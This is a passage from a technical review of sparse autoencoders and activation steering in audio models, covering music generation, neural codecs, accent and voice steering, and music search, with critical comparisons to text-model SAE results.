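*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with a difference-of-means vector at matched levels of disturbance to the sound. The researchers tested nine concepts, such as piano, female vocals and tempo, in Ace-Step, which generates music by refining noise. For each method, they tried 15 strengths in each direction and measured how far the music moved from the unsteered version and how much closer it came to the target. They scored each method by the area under the curve that plots these two measurements against each other.

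They first looked for the layers where the prompt controls the music. In one cross-attention layer at a time, they replaced the information from a prompt such as "male voice" with that from "female voice" and checked whether the output changed accordingly. Two of 24 layers had most of the effect. The results below give the area according to two models that compare sound with text, and listeners' ratings from 1 to 5 of whether the concept appeared without breaking the original music:

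| Steering method | MuQ | CLAP | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.075 | 0.046 | – |
| Difference of means, two layers | 0.104 | 0.065 | 3.32 |
| SAE features, two layers | 0.118 | 0.070 | 3.22 |

The SAE has a small lead in the automatic scores, but the gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty of each MuQ score, 0.019. Listeners slightly preferred the plain vector. Both methods used labelled pairs of prompts, because Staniszewski and colleagues needed them to choose the SAE features too. Restricting the plain vector to two layers helped it about twice as much as switching to an SAE did, so the choice of where to steer mattered more here than the method of finding the direction.

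The SAE looked useful for combining concepts, such as piano, violin and a slower tempo. It had the best score for five of nine combinations, compared with three for the plain vector in the same layers. This could be because SAE directions interfere less with each other, but nine combinations are too few to be sure.

### Latents built to rebuild the waveform

All these methods work on the model that composes the music. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues analysed the compressed vectors, or latents, of four audio models. Two are music generators with continuous latents, Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm, and two are codecs that use a fixed set of codes, EnCodec and WavTokenizer.

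Their SAE has an additional step. After ReLU, it divides the list of $m$ feature values $h$ by its root mean square (RMS):

$$f_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

This keeps the overall size of the features constant, and Paek and colleagues found that it prevented artefacts when they edited the features. But in their equations, the L1 penalty meant to make the features sparse applies to $h$, while the decoder receives $f$. Multiplying every $h_j$ by 0.01 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing $f$ or the reconstruction. Training could therefore lower the penalty by shrinking every $h_j$ instead of switching features off. Applying the penalty to $f$ would avoid this problem, and the code may do so.

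Paek and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to read acoustic properties from all the features at once:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W f + b)$$

Accuracy for pitch was 75 to 87%, with 66 possible pitches. Loudness and timbre each had 20 levels, with timbre represented by the spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is. Accuracy for loudness was 56 to 63% with EnCodec and 17 to 49% with the other latents. Accuracy for timbre was at most 46%.

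The pitch labels came from CREPE, a program that estimates one pitch at a time. About 60% of the 31 hours of audio was four-part chorales, where a single pitch leaves out the other voices, and drums, where pitch is hard to define. The classifier may partly have learned CREPE's biases. Paek and colleagues also didn't train the same classifier on the original latents, so the accuracies don't show that the SAE made any information easier to extract.

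To edit audio, they add the classifier's weights for a target, such as the note C5, to the features, then normalise again and decode. They illustrate this with spectrograms of a chorale in which pitch, loudness and brightness each change while the rest stays largely the same. They report no error rates or listening tests.

The same classifiers can track a song's properties while DiffRhythm generates it. Across 500 prompts, pitch settled first, at around step 21 of 32, followed by timbre and then loudness. This order is consistent with the model fixing the notes before the details, but pitch is also the property that the classifiers predict best. They were trained on finished audio, and noise in the unfinished latents may make them fail more readily for some properties than for others.

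### Whether EnCodec is sparse enough

Aparin and colleagues left EnCodec out of *AudioSAE* because the features they obtained were not sparse enough, whereas Paek and colleagues report usable results on the same codec. These findings don't conflict, because Paek and colleagues' features don't seem very sparse either. They report a sparsity of 0.55 to 0.95 for EnCodec, presumably the share of inactive features. Even at 0.95, their smallest dictionary, which has 2,048 features, would use about 100 active features to describe a vector of 128 numbers, and their largest would use about 800. The Whisper SAEs use 50 active features to describe 768 numbers.

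Aparin and colleagues needed features that a person could interpret one by one, which is impractical if hundreds are active at once. Paek and colleagues instead trained a classifier on all the features, using labels, and its accuracy for pitch hardly depended on sparsity. So EnCodec's latents can contain pitch in a form that a classifier can use and still be a poor target for an SAE.

The way codecs store sound can also make an SAE look more informative than it is. At 6 kilobits per second, EnCodec represents each frame as the sum of eight stored vectors, one from each of eight sets of 1,024. Its quantised latents are therefore already exactly sparse, with eight of 8,192 directions active in each frame. An SAE with enough features could in principle learn these stored vectors and achieve perfect sparsity and reconstruction, but its features would show only how the codec rounds sound.

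WavTokenizer's sparsity was 0.993 to 0.999, which Paek and colleagues suggest is because its tokens already represent well-separated features. But WavTokenizer picks each frame's vector from a single set of 4,096, so a large SAE could also reach this sparsity by assigning a feature to every stored vector. Checking whether different stored vectors share features would distinguish the two explanations.

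*Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes a "semantic-acoustic" autoencoder that produces about 11 vectors per second, each with 256 entries. If this design makes the latents carry more meaning than EnCodec's, they may suit SAEs better.

### Which codecs keep a speaker's accent

Speech codecs already differ in this respect. SpeechTokenizer and Mimi learned partly by imitating the activations of HuBERT and WavLM, while EnCodec and DAC learned only to reproduce sound. In the accent study *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shih-Heng Wang and colleagues averaged each codec's latents over a recording and trained a classifier to tell North American from British speakers. They then repeated this with SAE features in three forms: complete, reduced to which features were active, and reduced to a sorted list of how strong the active ones were. These are the F1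 scores for the original vectors and the changes in percentage points, with ten times as many features as latent entries and the strictest sparsity:

| Codec | Original | Complete features | Which are active | How strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

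Mimi and SpeechTokenizer preserve accent information best, mainly in which features are active, as we would hope if some features represented accents. In EnCodec, knowing which features are active doesn't help identify accents. A classifier given this information scores 41.3, the same as one that always answers "North American".

For DAC, a classifier that knows how strong the active features are, but not which features they are, still scores about 75, so it cannot be relying on a specific accent feature. The recordings come from 11 datasets, and if American and British speakers were unevenly distributed among them, the strengths might reflect microphones or background noise. Shih-Heng Wang and colleagues instead conclude that DAC stores accent in the strengths, and they rank DAC among the most interpretable codecs.

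EnCodec also had fewer active features, because their number was set at 5% of the latent's length. This gives 7 for EnCodec and 52 for DAC. Wang and colleagues mention this limitation, but it can't explain why EnCodec lost only 9.7 points at 1.5 kilobits per second, since its latents have the same length at every bitrate. At that rate, each frame is the sum of two stored vectors, which may be easier to separate.

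### Steering a voice through a codec

In a follow-up on age, gender and accent, the same researchers trained SAEs on single frames of five codecs and ran classifiers on the decoded speech. To steer from one group of speakers to another, they found 30 features for each group that were active more often for that group than for the other. Wherever one of these features was active, they set it to $+\alpha$ if it belonged to the target group and $-\alpha$ if it belonged to the original one.

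Setting $\alpha = 0$ switches off the features of both groups, so the change is the same whichever way the researchers intend to steer. This alone made the classifier rate women's voices as much less female in all five codecs, and British speakers as much more American in three. Those shifts come from removing information, so they aren't evidence that a feature can add a trait. Changes that grow with $\alpha$ are better evidence. At $\alpha = 20$, male voices reached a female probability close to 1 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen3-TTS tokenizer. Making voices sound older was harder. The best result raised young speakers' predicted age to 52, compared with an average of about 63 for real speakers over 60, and EnCodec's voices never sounded older.

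Steering random features in Mimi had smaller effects. This control is somewhat weak because the method changes a feature only where it is active, and the selection had excluded rarely active features, so steering random ones probably altered fewer frames. Steering also generally increased the word error rate and lowered predicted sound quality, which the group takes as a sign that the selected features carry information about speech besides the trait.

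### Steering a music search

Music search engines often represent each track as one vector and return the tracks nearest to the query. Steering can then change the query instead of a generated sound, for example to find similar music with more piano. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (Guinot, Riou and colleagues) uses models that place music and text in the same space. Its SAEs have 4,096 features and were trained on vectors that CLAP and MuQ produced from ten-second music clips.

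A user can type any concept, so the system has to find the matching features without labelled clips. The usual shortcut of picking the features whose directions lie closest to the text's vector works poorly, because these models place music and text vectors in somewhat separate regions even when their meanings match. For example, the feature closest to the words "electric guitar" may rarely be active on recordings of one.

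Guinot and colleagues look for a combination of features instead. With $z_c$ for the text's vector and $D$ for the SAE's decoder, they search for the sparse list $s$ that minimises

$$d_{\cos}(z_c,\, D(s)) + \gamma\,\Gamma(D(s))$$

The first term is small if the decoded vector points in the same direction as the text. The second, $\Gamma$, grows as the vector moves away from where real music lies. The search takes about 20 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

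As a test, small classifiers were trained to detect a concept in music from the selected features alone. The AUC was about 50% with the closest features, no better than guessing, and 65 to 80% with the combination. The selected features were also active in recordings of the concept 10 to 70% more often, depending on the sparsity. The shortcut can therefore give a reasonable-looking name to a feature that is irrelevant to the sound.

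To steer a search, they add the selected combination $u_c$ to the query's features, or subtract it without letting any feature fall below zero:

$$s' = s + \alpha u_c \qquad\text{or}\qquad s' = \max(0,\, s - \alpha u_c)$$

They decode $s'$ and search for the nearest tracks. On 20 common tags, the combinations changed the concept more than the closest features did, for the same amount of unwanted change in other tags. Some settings still gave poor results.

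Guinot and colleagues compare ways of choosing SAE features, but they don't compare the SAE with simpler edits. One could add the text's vector directly to the query, or add the average vector of tracks tagged "piano" minus the average of the rest. The first needs no labels or SAE, although it would probably pull the query towards the text region. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) addresses the separation between text and music embeddings during training, using pairs of music and captions so that both can share features. This would make features easier to name, but every training clip would need a caption.

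## How audio compares with text and images

Audio researchers take most of their standards from work on text. They ask how easily people can name a feature, how few features a concept needs and how reliably a feature steers the model, and they often say that text SAEs do better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of text SAEs, cautions that results about the geometry of text features don't automatically hold for other inputs. Features in two modalities can share the label "laughter" but have different directions or play different roles in the model. Most comparisons are also indirect, because the text and audio SAEs come from different networks, with different training data and scoring. Two studies avoid much of this problem by comparing text and speech inside one network.

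### Text and speech in one synthesiser

CosyVoice 3's language model reads text tokens and then produces speech tokens in the same residual stream. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* trains each SAE on both kinds of token, so text and speech share the same network, dictionary and number of active features. Koriagin and colleagues classified each feature by the 20 positions where it was most active. It is a speech feature if at least 16 of those positions are speech tokens, a text feature if at most four are, and mixed otherwise.

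To test the automatic names, they gave Gemini 3.0 Pro the five strongest examples of a feature and asked for a one-sentence description. Gemini then received weaker examples of the same feature, shuffled with examples of other features, and rated from 0 to 10 how well each one fitted the description. The scores are AUROCs (another name for AUC), so 0.5 is guessing. At layer 20, the test covered all 668 mixed features and 668 of each other kind:

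| Kind of feature | Layer 20 | Range over the layers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Speech | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

The gap is large and appears in every layer scored, but the test is easier for text. In a text example, a marker shows the exact token that activated the feature. A speech example is a one-second clip, or 25 tokens, and Gemini is told only that the relevant moment is near the middle. If a second of speech contains 12 phonemes and /k/ makes up 3% of all phonemes, about 31% of unrelated clips contain a /k/ somewhere, and the judge has to detect that it is in the wrong place. Hiding the marker in the text examples would make the two tests more alike.

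Many of the text features are also very simple. One responds to the letters "ang" in words such as "angry" and "hanging", and another responds to four-digit years. A judge can check such names almost by matching strings. A synthesiser also needs to represent the meaning of a text less than a chatbot does, so the 0.921 may be weak evidence of how well people can name abstract features in an ordinary language model.

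The same Gemini model wrote the names and scored them. Koriagin and colleagues point out that an error it makes consistently would raise the scores. Scores for speech could also be too low, because if Gemini can't detect a phonetic detail, a good feature gets a poor name and then a poor score. Without human listeners, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the features and how much from what Gemini fails to detect.

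Koriagin and colleagues measured how well the SAE reconstructs speech and text, which doesn't require a judge. They calculated explained variance separately for each kind of token, relative to that kind's own average. At layer 4, the SAE reconstructed speech slightly better than text (0.992 against 0.986). Text was ahead by 0.065 at layer 16 and by 0.080 at layer 20, where overall explained variance was lowest, at 0.82. In the last layer, the gap shrank to 0.015. A shortage of speech examples is unlikely to explain the gap, because speech tokens probably outnumber text tokens in the training data. Ten seconds of speech contain perhaps 30 words but produce 250 tokens.

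The paper attributes the gap to a larger and less predictable vocabulary of speech tokens. It is doubtful that the speech vocabulary is larger, because Qwen's text vocabulary has roughly 150,000 entries and speech tokenisers of this kind usually have a few thousand. A difference in vocabulary should also show in the early layers, where speech did at least as well as text. The gap may instead be due more to the synthesiser's task than to sound itself. At a speech position, the late layers have to work out the next sound, whereas at a text position there is no next word to predict, so the activation may contain less.

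### How the kinds of feature change with depth

In the same experiment, the mix of features shifts strongly from layer to layer. At layer 0, 45.1% are speech features, 42.6% mixed and 12.3% text. The mixed share peaks at 47.3% at layer 12, is still 40.9% at layer 14, and falls to 4.1% at layer 20, where 74.3% are speech features. In the last layer, 83.1% are text features. (The paper gives the number of layers as 28 in one place and 24 in another. Its last layer is number 23, which fits 24.)

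Koriagin and colleagues describe the middle layers as fusing text and speech, and layers 16 to 20 as committing to sound. The drop in mixed features after layer 14 is too large to ignore, but a mixed feature doesn't necessarily link a word to its pronunciation. At layer 0, which they describe as the output of the embedding step, 42.6% of the features are already mixed, even though each activation reflects only the token at its position because no information has moved between positions yet. Most of these features are probably directions that some text and speech tokens happen to share. The low naming scores for mixed features fit this, although a few are convincing, such as one for the word "middle" in both writing and speech.

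The return to text in the last layer may be an artifact of the sample. One would expect speech features there, because that layer feeds the prediction of speech tokens. But according to the paper, the sequences for this layer were much shorter than for the others and consisted mainly of text positions. With few speech tokens, even a feature that responds to both text and speech would have mostly text among its top 20.

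### The same sentence, spoken and written

The other comparison within a network uses circuits instead of SAEs. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox statements such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font", both as text and as synthetic speech, and had the models answer a question about each one. Audio circuits generally recovered less of the models' ability to answer than text circuits of the same size. To recover over 80% of that ability, they used circuits containing 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

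Matching the content makes this comparison better than most, but two things favour text. First, the method replaces the remaining components' activations with those from a statement in which one word differs ("open" for "closed"). In text, this swap can leave all the other words in the same positions. In speech, a longer or shorter word shifts everything after it, so the replacement activations come from different sounds unless the recordings are aligned. Second, the language models inside these systems, including the one in CosyVoice 3, which builds on Qwen2.5, learned to process text long before they were connected to audio. Audio circuits could be less compact because the models learned audio later, in which case a model trained on speech from the beginning might not show the gap.

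The difference is mainly in how the models process the statement. In Qwen2-Audio, the text and audio circuits share almost no components at the statement positions, with a chance-corrected overlap of about 0.01. In Ultravox, the overlap there is above 0.40. The overlap is 0.54 to 0.68 at the question positions and 0.66 to 0.89 where the model generates its answer. Swapping the text and audio circuits at those later positions hardly affected the answers, while swapping them at the statement reduced performance to near chance. An SAE trained only on the answer positions of an audio-language model might therefore look much like a text SAE.

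The study mainly aimed to find out why these models follow text over sound. When a recording and a transcript disagreed and the transcript came last, Qwen2-Audio followed the transcript about 70% of the time. When the recording came last, the model followed each about equally often. Ultravox followed the transcript more often in either order. In one of the four tasks, removing the text circuit at the text positions raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 33% to 82% in Qwen2-Audio and from 37% to 92% in Ultravox.

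The result shows that the model still has the spoken information, but it doesn't establish Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. Removing the text circuit also removes most of the contradictory evidence, so the answers would follow the sound even if the two sources had merely competed. Cho and colleagues' remedy, copying the late-layer activations at the audio positions back into earlier layers, raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. They treat 0.5 as the ideal balance, but random guessing between the two options would also score 0.5.

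### HuBERT and Whisper against Gemma 2

For a comparison across networks, Aparin and colleagues applied their overlap measure to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's text model Gemma 2. They used SAEs from layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 24. The raw counts are misleading because the Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 features and the audio ones 6,144. As percentages of the dictionary, from the earliest layer to the latest, they are:

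| Model | Features with a match in the next layer tested | Features with a duplicate in the same SAE |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 1.5, 4.2, 7.4, 23.9 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.7, 5.7, 3.6 |
| Whisper small | 15.0, 21.1, 10.3, 43.8 | 12.9, 12.3, 12.8, 3.6, 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 20.5, 19.8, 19.6, 17.7 | 28.9, 47.8, 19.4, 43.4, 16.7 |

Aparin and colleagues conclude that their SAEs are less redundant than Gemma's and have comparable overlap between the last layers. The numbers support both conclusions. In the early layers, however, HuBERT's features change almost completely from one tested layer to the next, while Gemma's overlap stays near 20% throughout.

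It is much less certain that any of this reflects a difference between audio and text. Gemma's share of duplicates rises from 29% to 48%, falls to 19% and rises again to 43%. There is no reason to expect these swings from text, so they probably come from the individual SAEs. Gemma Scope has several SAEs for each layer, with different numbers of active features, and the description of the comparison doesn't list which ones were used. All of them also reportedly started from the same random values, which could make features in different layers more alike.

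The overlap measure can miss duplicate features in audio because of small differences in timing, whereas two text features for the same word are active at exactly the same token. This may explain part of the audio SAEs' low redundancy. Dictionary size is a smaller problem than it seems. If the text model is the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose activations have 2,304 entries, the expansion factor is about 7, close to the 8 of the audio SAEs.

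Text SAEs have also changed since then. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a newer collection whose training penalises features that are active too often and uses a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. The aim is to reduce feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does. In audio, for example, a vowel feature might not activate on /a/ because /a/ has its own feature. A new comparison would have to use these SAEs, and ideally audio SAEs trained the same way.

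*AudioSAE* argues that erasing a speech concept takes hundreds to thousands of features, while tens are enough to erase gender or occupation in text. The audio figure comes from its own removal experiments. For the text figure, it cites a paper by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) whose title is about unlearning knowledge in language models, which is a different task from erasing gender. The tests of success may also differ, and the audio figure depends heavily on the classifier used to check whether a concept is gone. The two figures can't be meaningfully compared until someone removes a text concept and a speech concept by the same procedure.

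HuBERT and Whisper shared very few features, but this may not be specific to audio. SAEs trained separately on vision models such as DINO and on CLIP, a model of images and text, also produce concept spaces that don't match. *SPARC* addresses this by training one shared set of features on all the models together. Audio researchers could do the same with HuBERT and Whisper. If the shared features reconstructed both models' activations well, the low overlap would turn out to be partly a result of training the SAEs separately.

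### Possible reasons for the gap

Weak naming models are the best-supported explanation for the poor names. The captioner in *AudioSAE* missed phonetic details, while Gemini named a CosyVoice 3 feature for /k/ precisely enough to score a perfect 1.00. Names evidently improve when the naming model is better at recognizing sounds. But the average score for speech features is still only 0.653, and weak naming models can't explain the difference in reconstruction. Having human phoneticians score a few dozen features would show how much the names could still improve.

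Short frames are more of a problem for the listener than for the SAE, since Choi and colleagues could do phonetic arithmetic with the activation from a single frame. The studies that trained SAEs on pooled recordings didn't train matching ones on individual frames, so it's unclear whether a longer time step would give clearer features.

Aparin and colleagues suggest that concepts such as accent need many features because they consist of many cues, spread over a recording. Duration alone can't be the reason. A speaker's gender also lasts for the whole recording, and far fewer features were enough to recognise it. (Gender was a choice between two classes and accent between five, which accounts for some of that.) In CosyVoice 3, a single feature often goes a long way. Koriagin and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the voice sample and measured how well the best single feature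 separated a concept from neutral speech:

| AUROC of the best single feature | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 0.805 | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.695 | 0.831 |
| Emotion (average of four) | 0.886 | 0.763 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.887 | 0.856 |
| Accent (average of eleven) | 0.762 | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.789 | 0.836 |

These scores are not strong evidence against the idea that speech concepts are always scattered, because the neutral speech came from one collection and the laughter, emotions and accents came from three others. From layer 12 onwards, a probe on the raw activations separated accents from neutral speech perfectly, even though the eleven accents include English and American. The neutral clips probably contain some of these accents too, so the probes may have detected how a collection was recorded. Repeating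 the test with accented and unaccented speech from the same collection would show whether they did.

How scattered a concept is seems to depend on the encoder's training. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, the caption-trained CLAP-HTSAT needed far fewer features per label than the speech encoders. That model also processes sound, so scattering can't be unavoidable in audio. If the captions made the difference, language models have the same advantage, because they learn from words throughout training.

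The most intuitive difference between audio and text is that sounds can overlap, but the results above hardly test the effect of this. CosyVoice 3 generates one voice at a time, and the vowel experiment used recordings of people saying single letters, so overlap can't explain the low naming scores or the hundreds of features needed to erase "A". It could still matter for music and everyday recordings. The closest evidence is that Whisper small's sparse features stopped responding when Batra and colleagues corrupted the audio, but corruption includes more than adding a second sound. A direct test would be to record which features are active for a dog and for a siren, mix the two sounds, and count how many of those features stay active.

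### Whether text SAEs are a good standard

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that SAEs work well on text, but researchers who study text models disagree about whether they do. Aparin and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which found that SAE features had no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks. Aparin and colleagues also cite work in which SAE features helped, for example in choosing training data, detecting AI-generated text and explaining why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly.

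Audio classification results look similar. In CosyVoice 3, a probe on raw activations detected laughter with an AUROC of 0.885 at layer 0 and 0.980 at layer 4, compared with 0.866 and 0.948 for a probe on all SAE features. From layer 8 onwards, both probes were practically perfect. Raw activations and SAE features also predicted Whisper's hallucinations about equally well. SAE features contain only the information in the activation, minus the reconstruction error, so they offer little improvement over a well-trained probe on raw activations with enough labels. SAEs are more promising where labels are missing or where someone wants to change a concept.

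*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in text models, partially weakening SAE features gave more precise control over a concept than partially weakening the model's own units. The paper also introduces a method that sets the amount of suppression based on how strongly a feature usually responds when the concept is present. This method removed concepts effectively and disturbed the model's predictions less than the alternatives did. The removal experiments on HuBERT set features to zero, so they don't show whether partial suppression would separate one vowel from the others more cleanly.

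The other dispute is about whether features that people can interpret are also the ones that steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three text models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, a language model described a sample of features and predicted where they would be active, which gave an interpretability score. The steering score combines three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether the output contains the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$):

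$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A harmonic mean is low when any one rating is low, so text that is full of the concept but unreadable scores close to zero. The audio studies have no equivalent combined score. They report laughter, word errors and voice similarity separately, or leave some of them out.

Wang and colleagues then compared the SAEs in pairs and asked how often the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank coefficient is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree:

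$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, meaning about 65% of the pairs agreed, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at about 50 active features, and was absent or slightly negative at 520 and above. Most of the audio SAEs have 100 or fewer active features, so if the pattern holds outside text, interpretability may be more informative for them than the overall figure suggests.

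Wang and colleagues chose features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens shifted. Steering with the features that caused the largest shifts improved the steering score by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. This makes good names a poor reason to expect good steering, but the comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't prove that a well-named feature steers no better than a badly named one in the same SAE.

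CosyVoice 3 fits this pattern loosely. Its speech features got mediocre naming scores, but the few that Koriagin and colleagues steered had very large effects. They had found those few partly by trying them out. A proper test in audio would need many SAEs for the same layer. Aparin and colleagues already trained ten per layer while looking for the best dictionary size and sparsity. Whisper's hallucination rate and word error rate could serve as the steering score.
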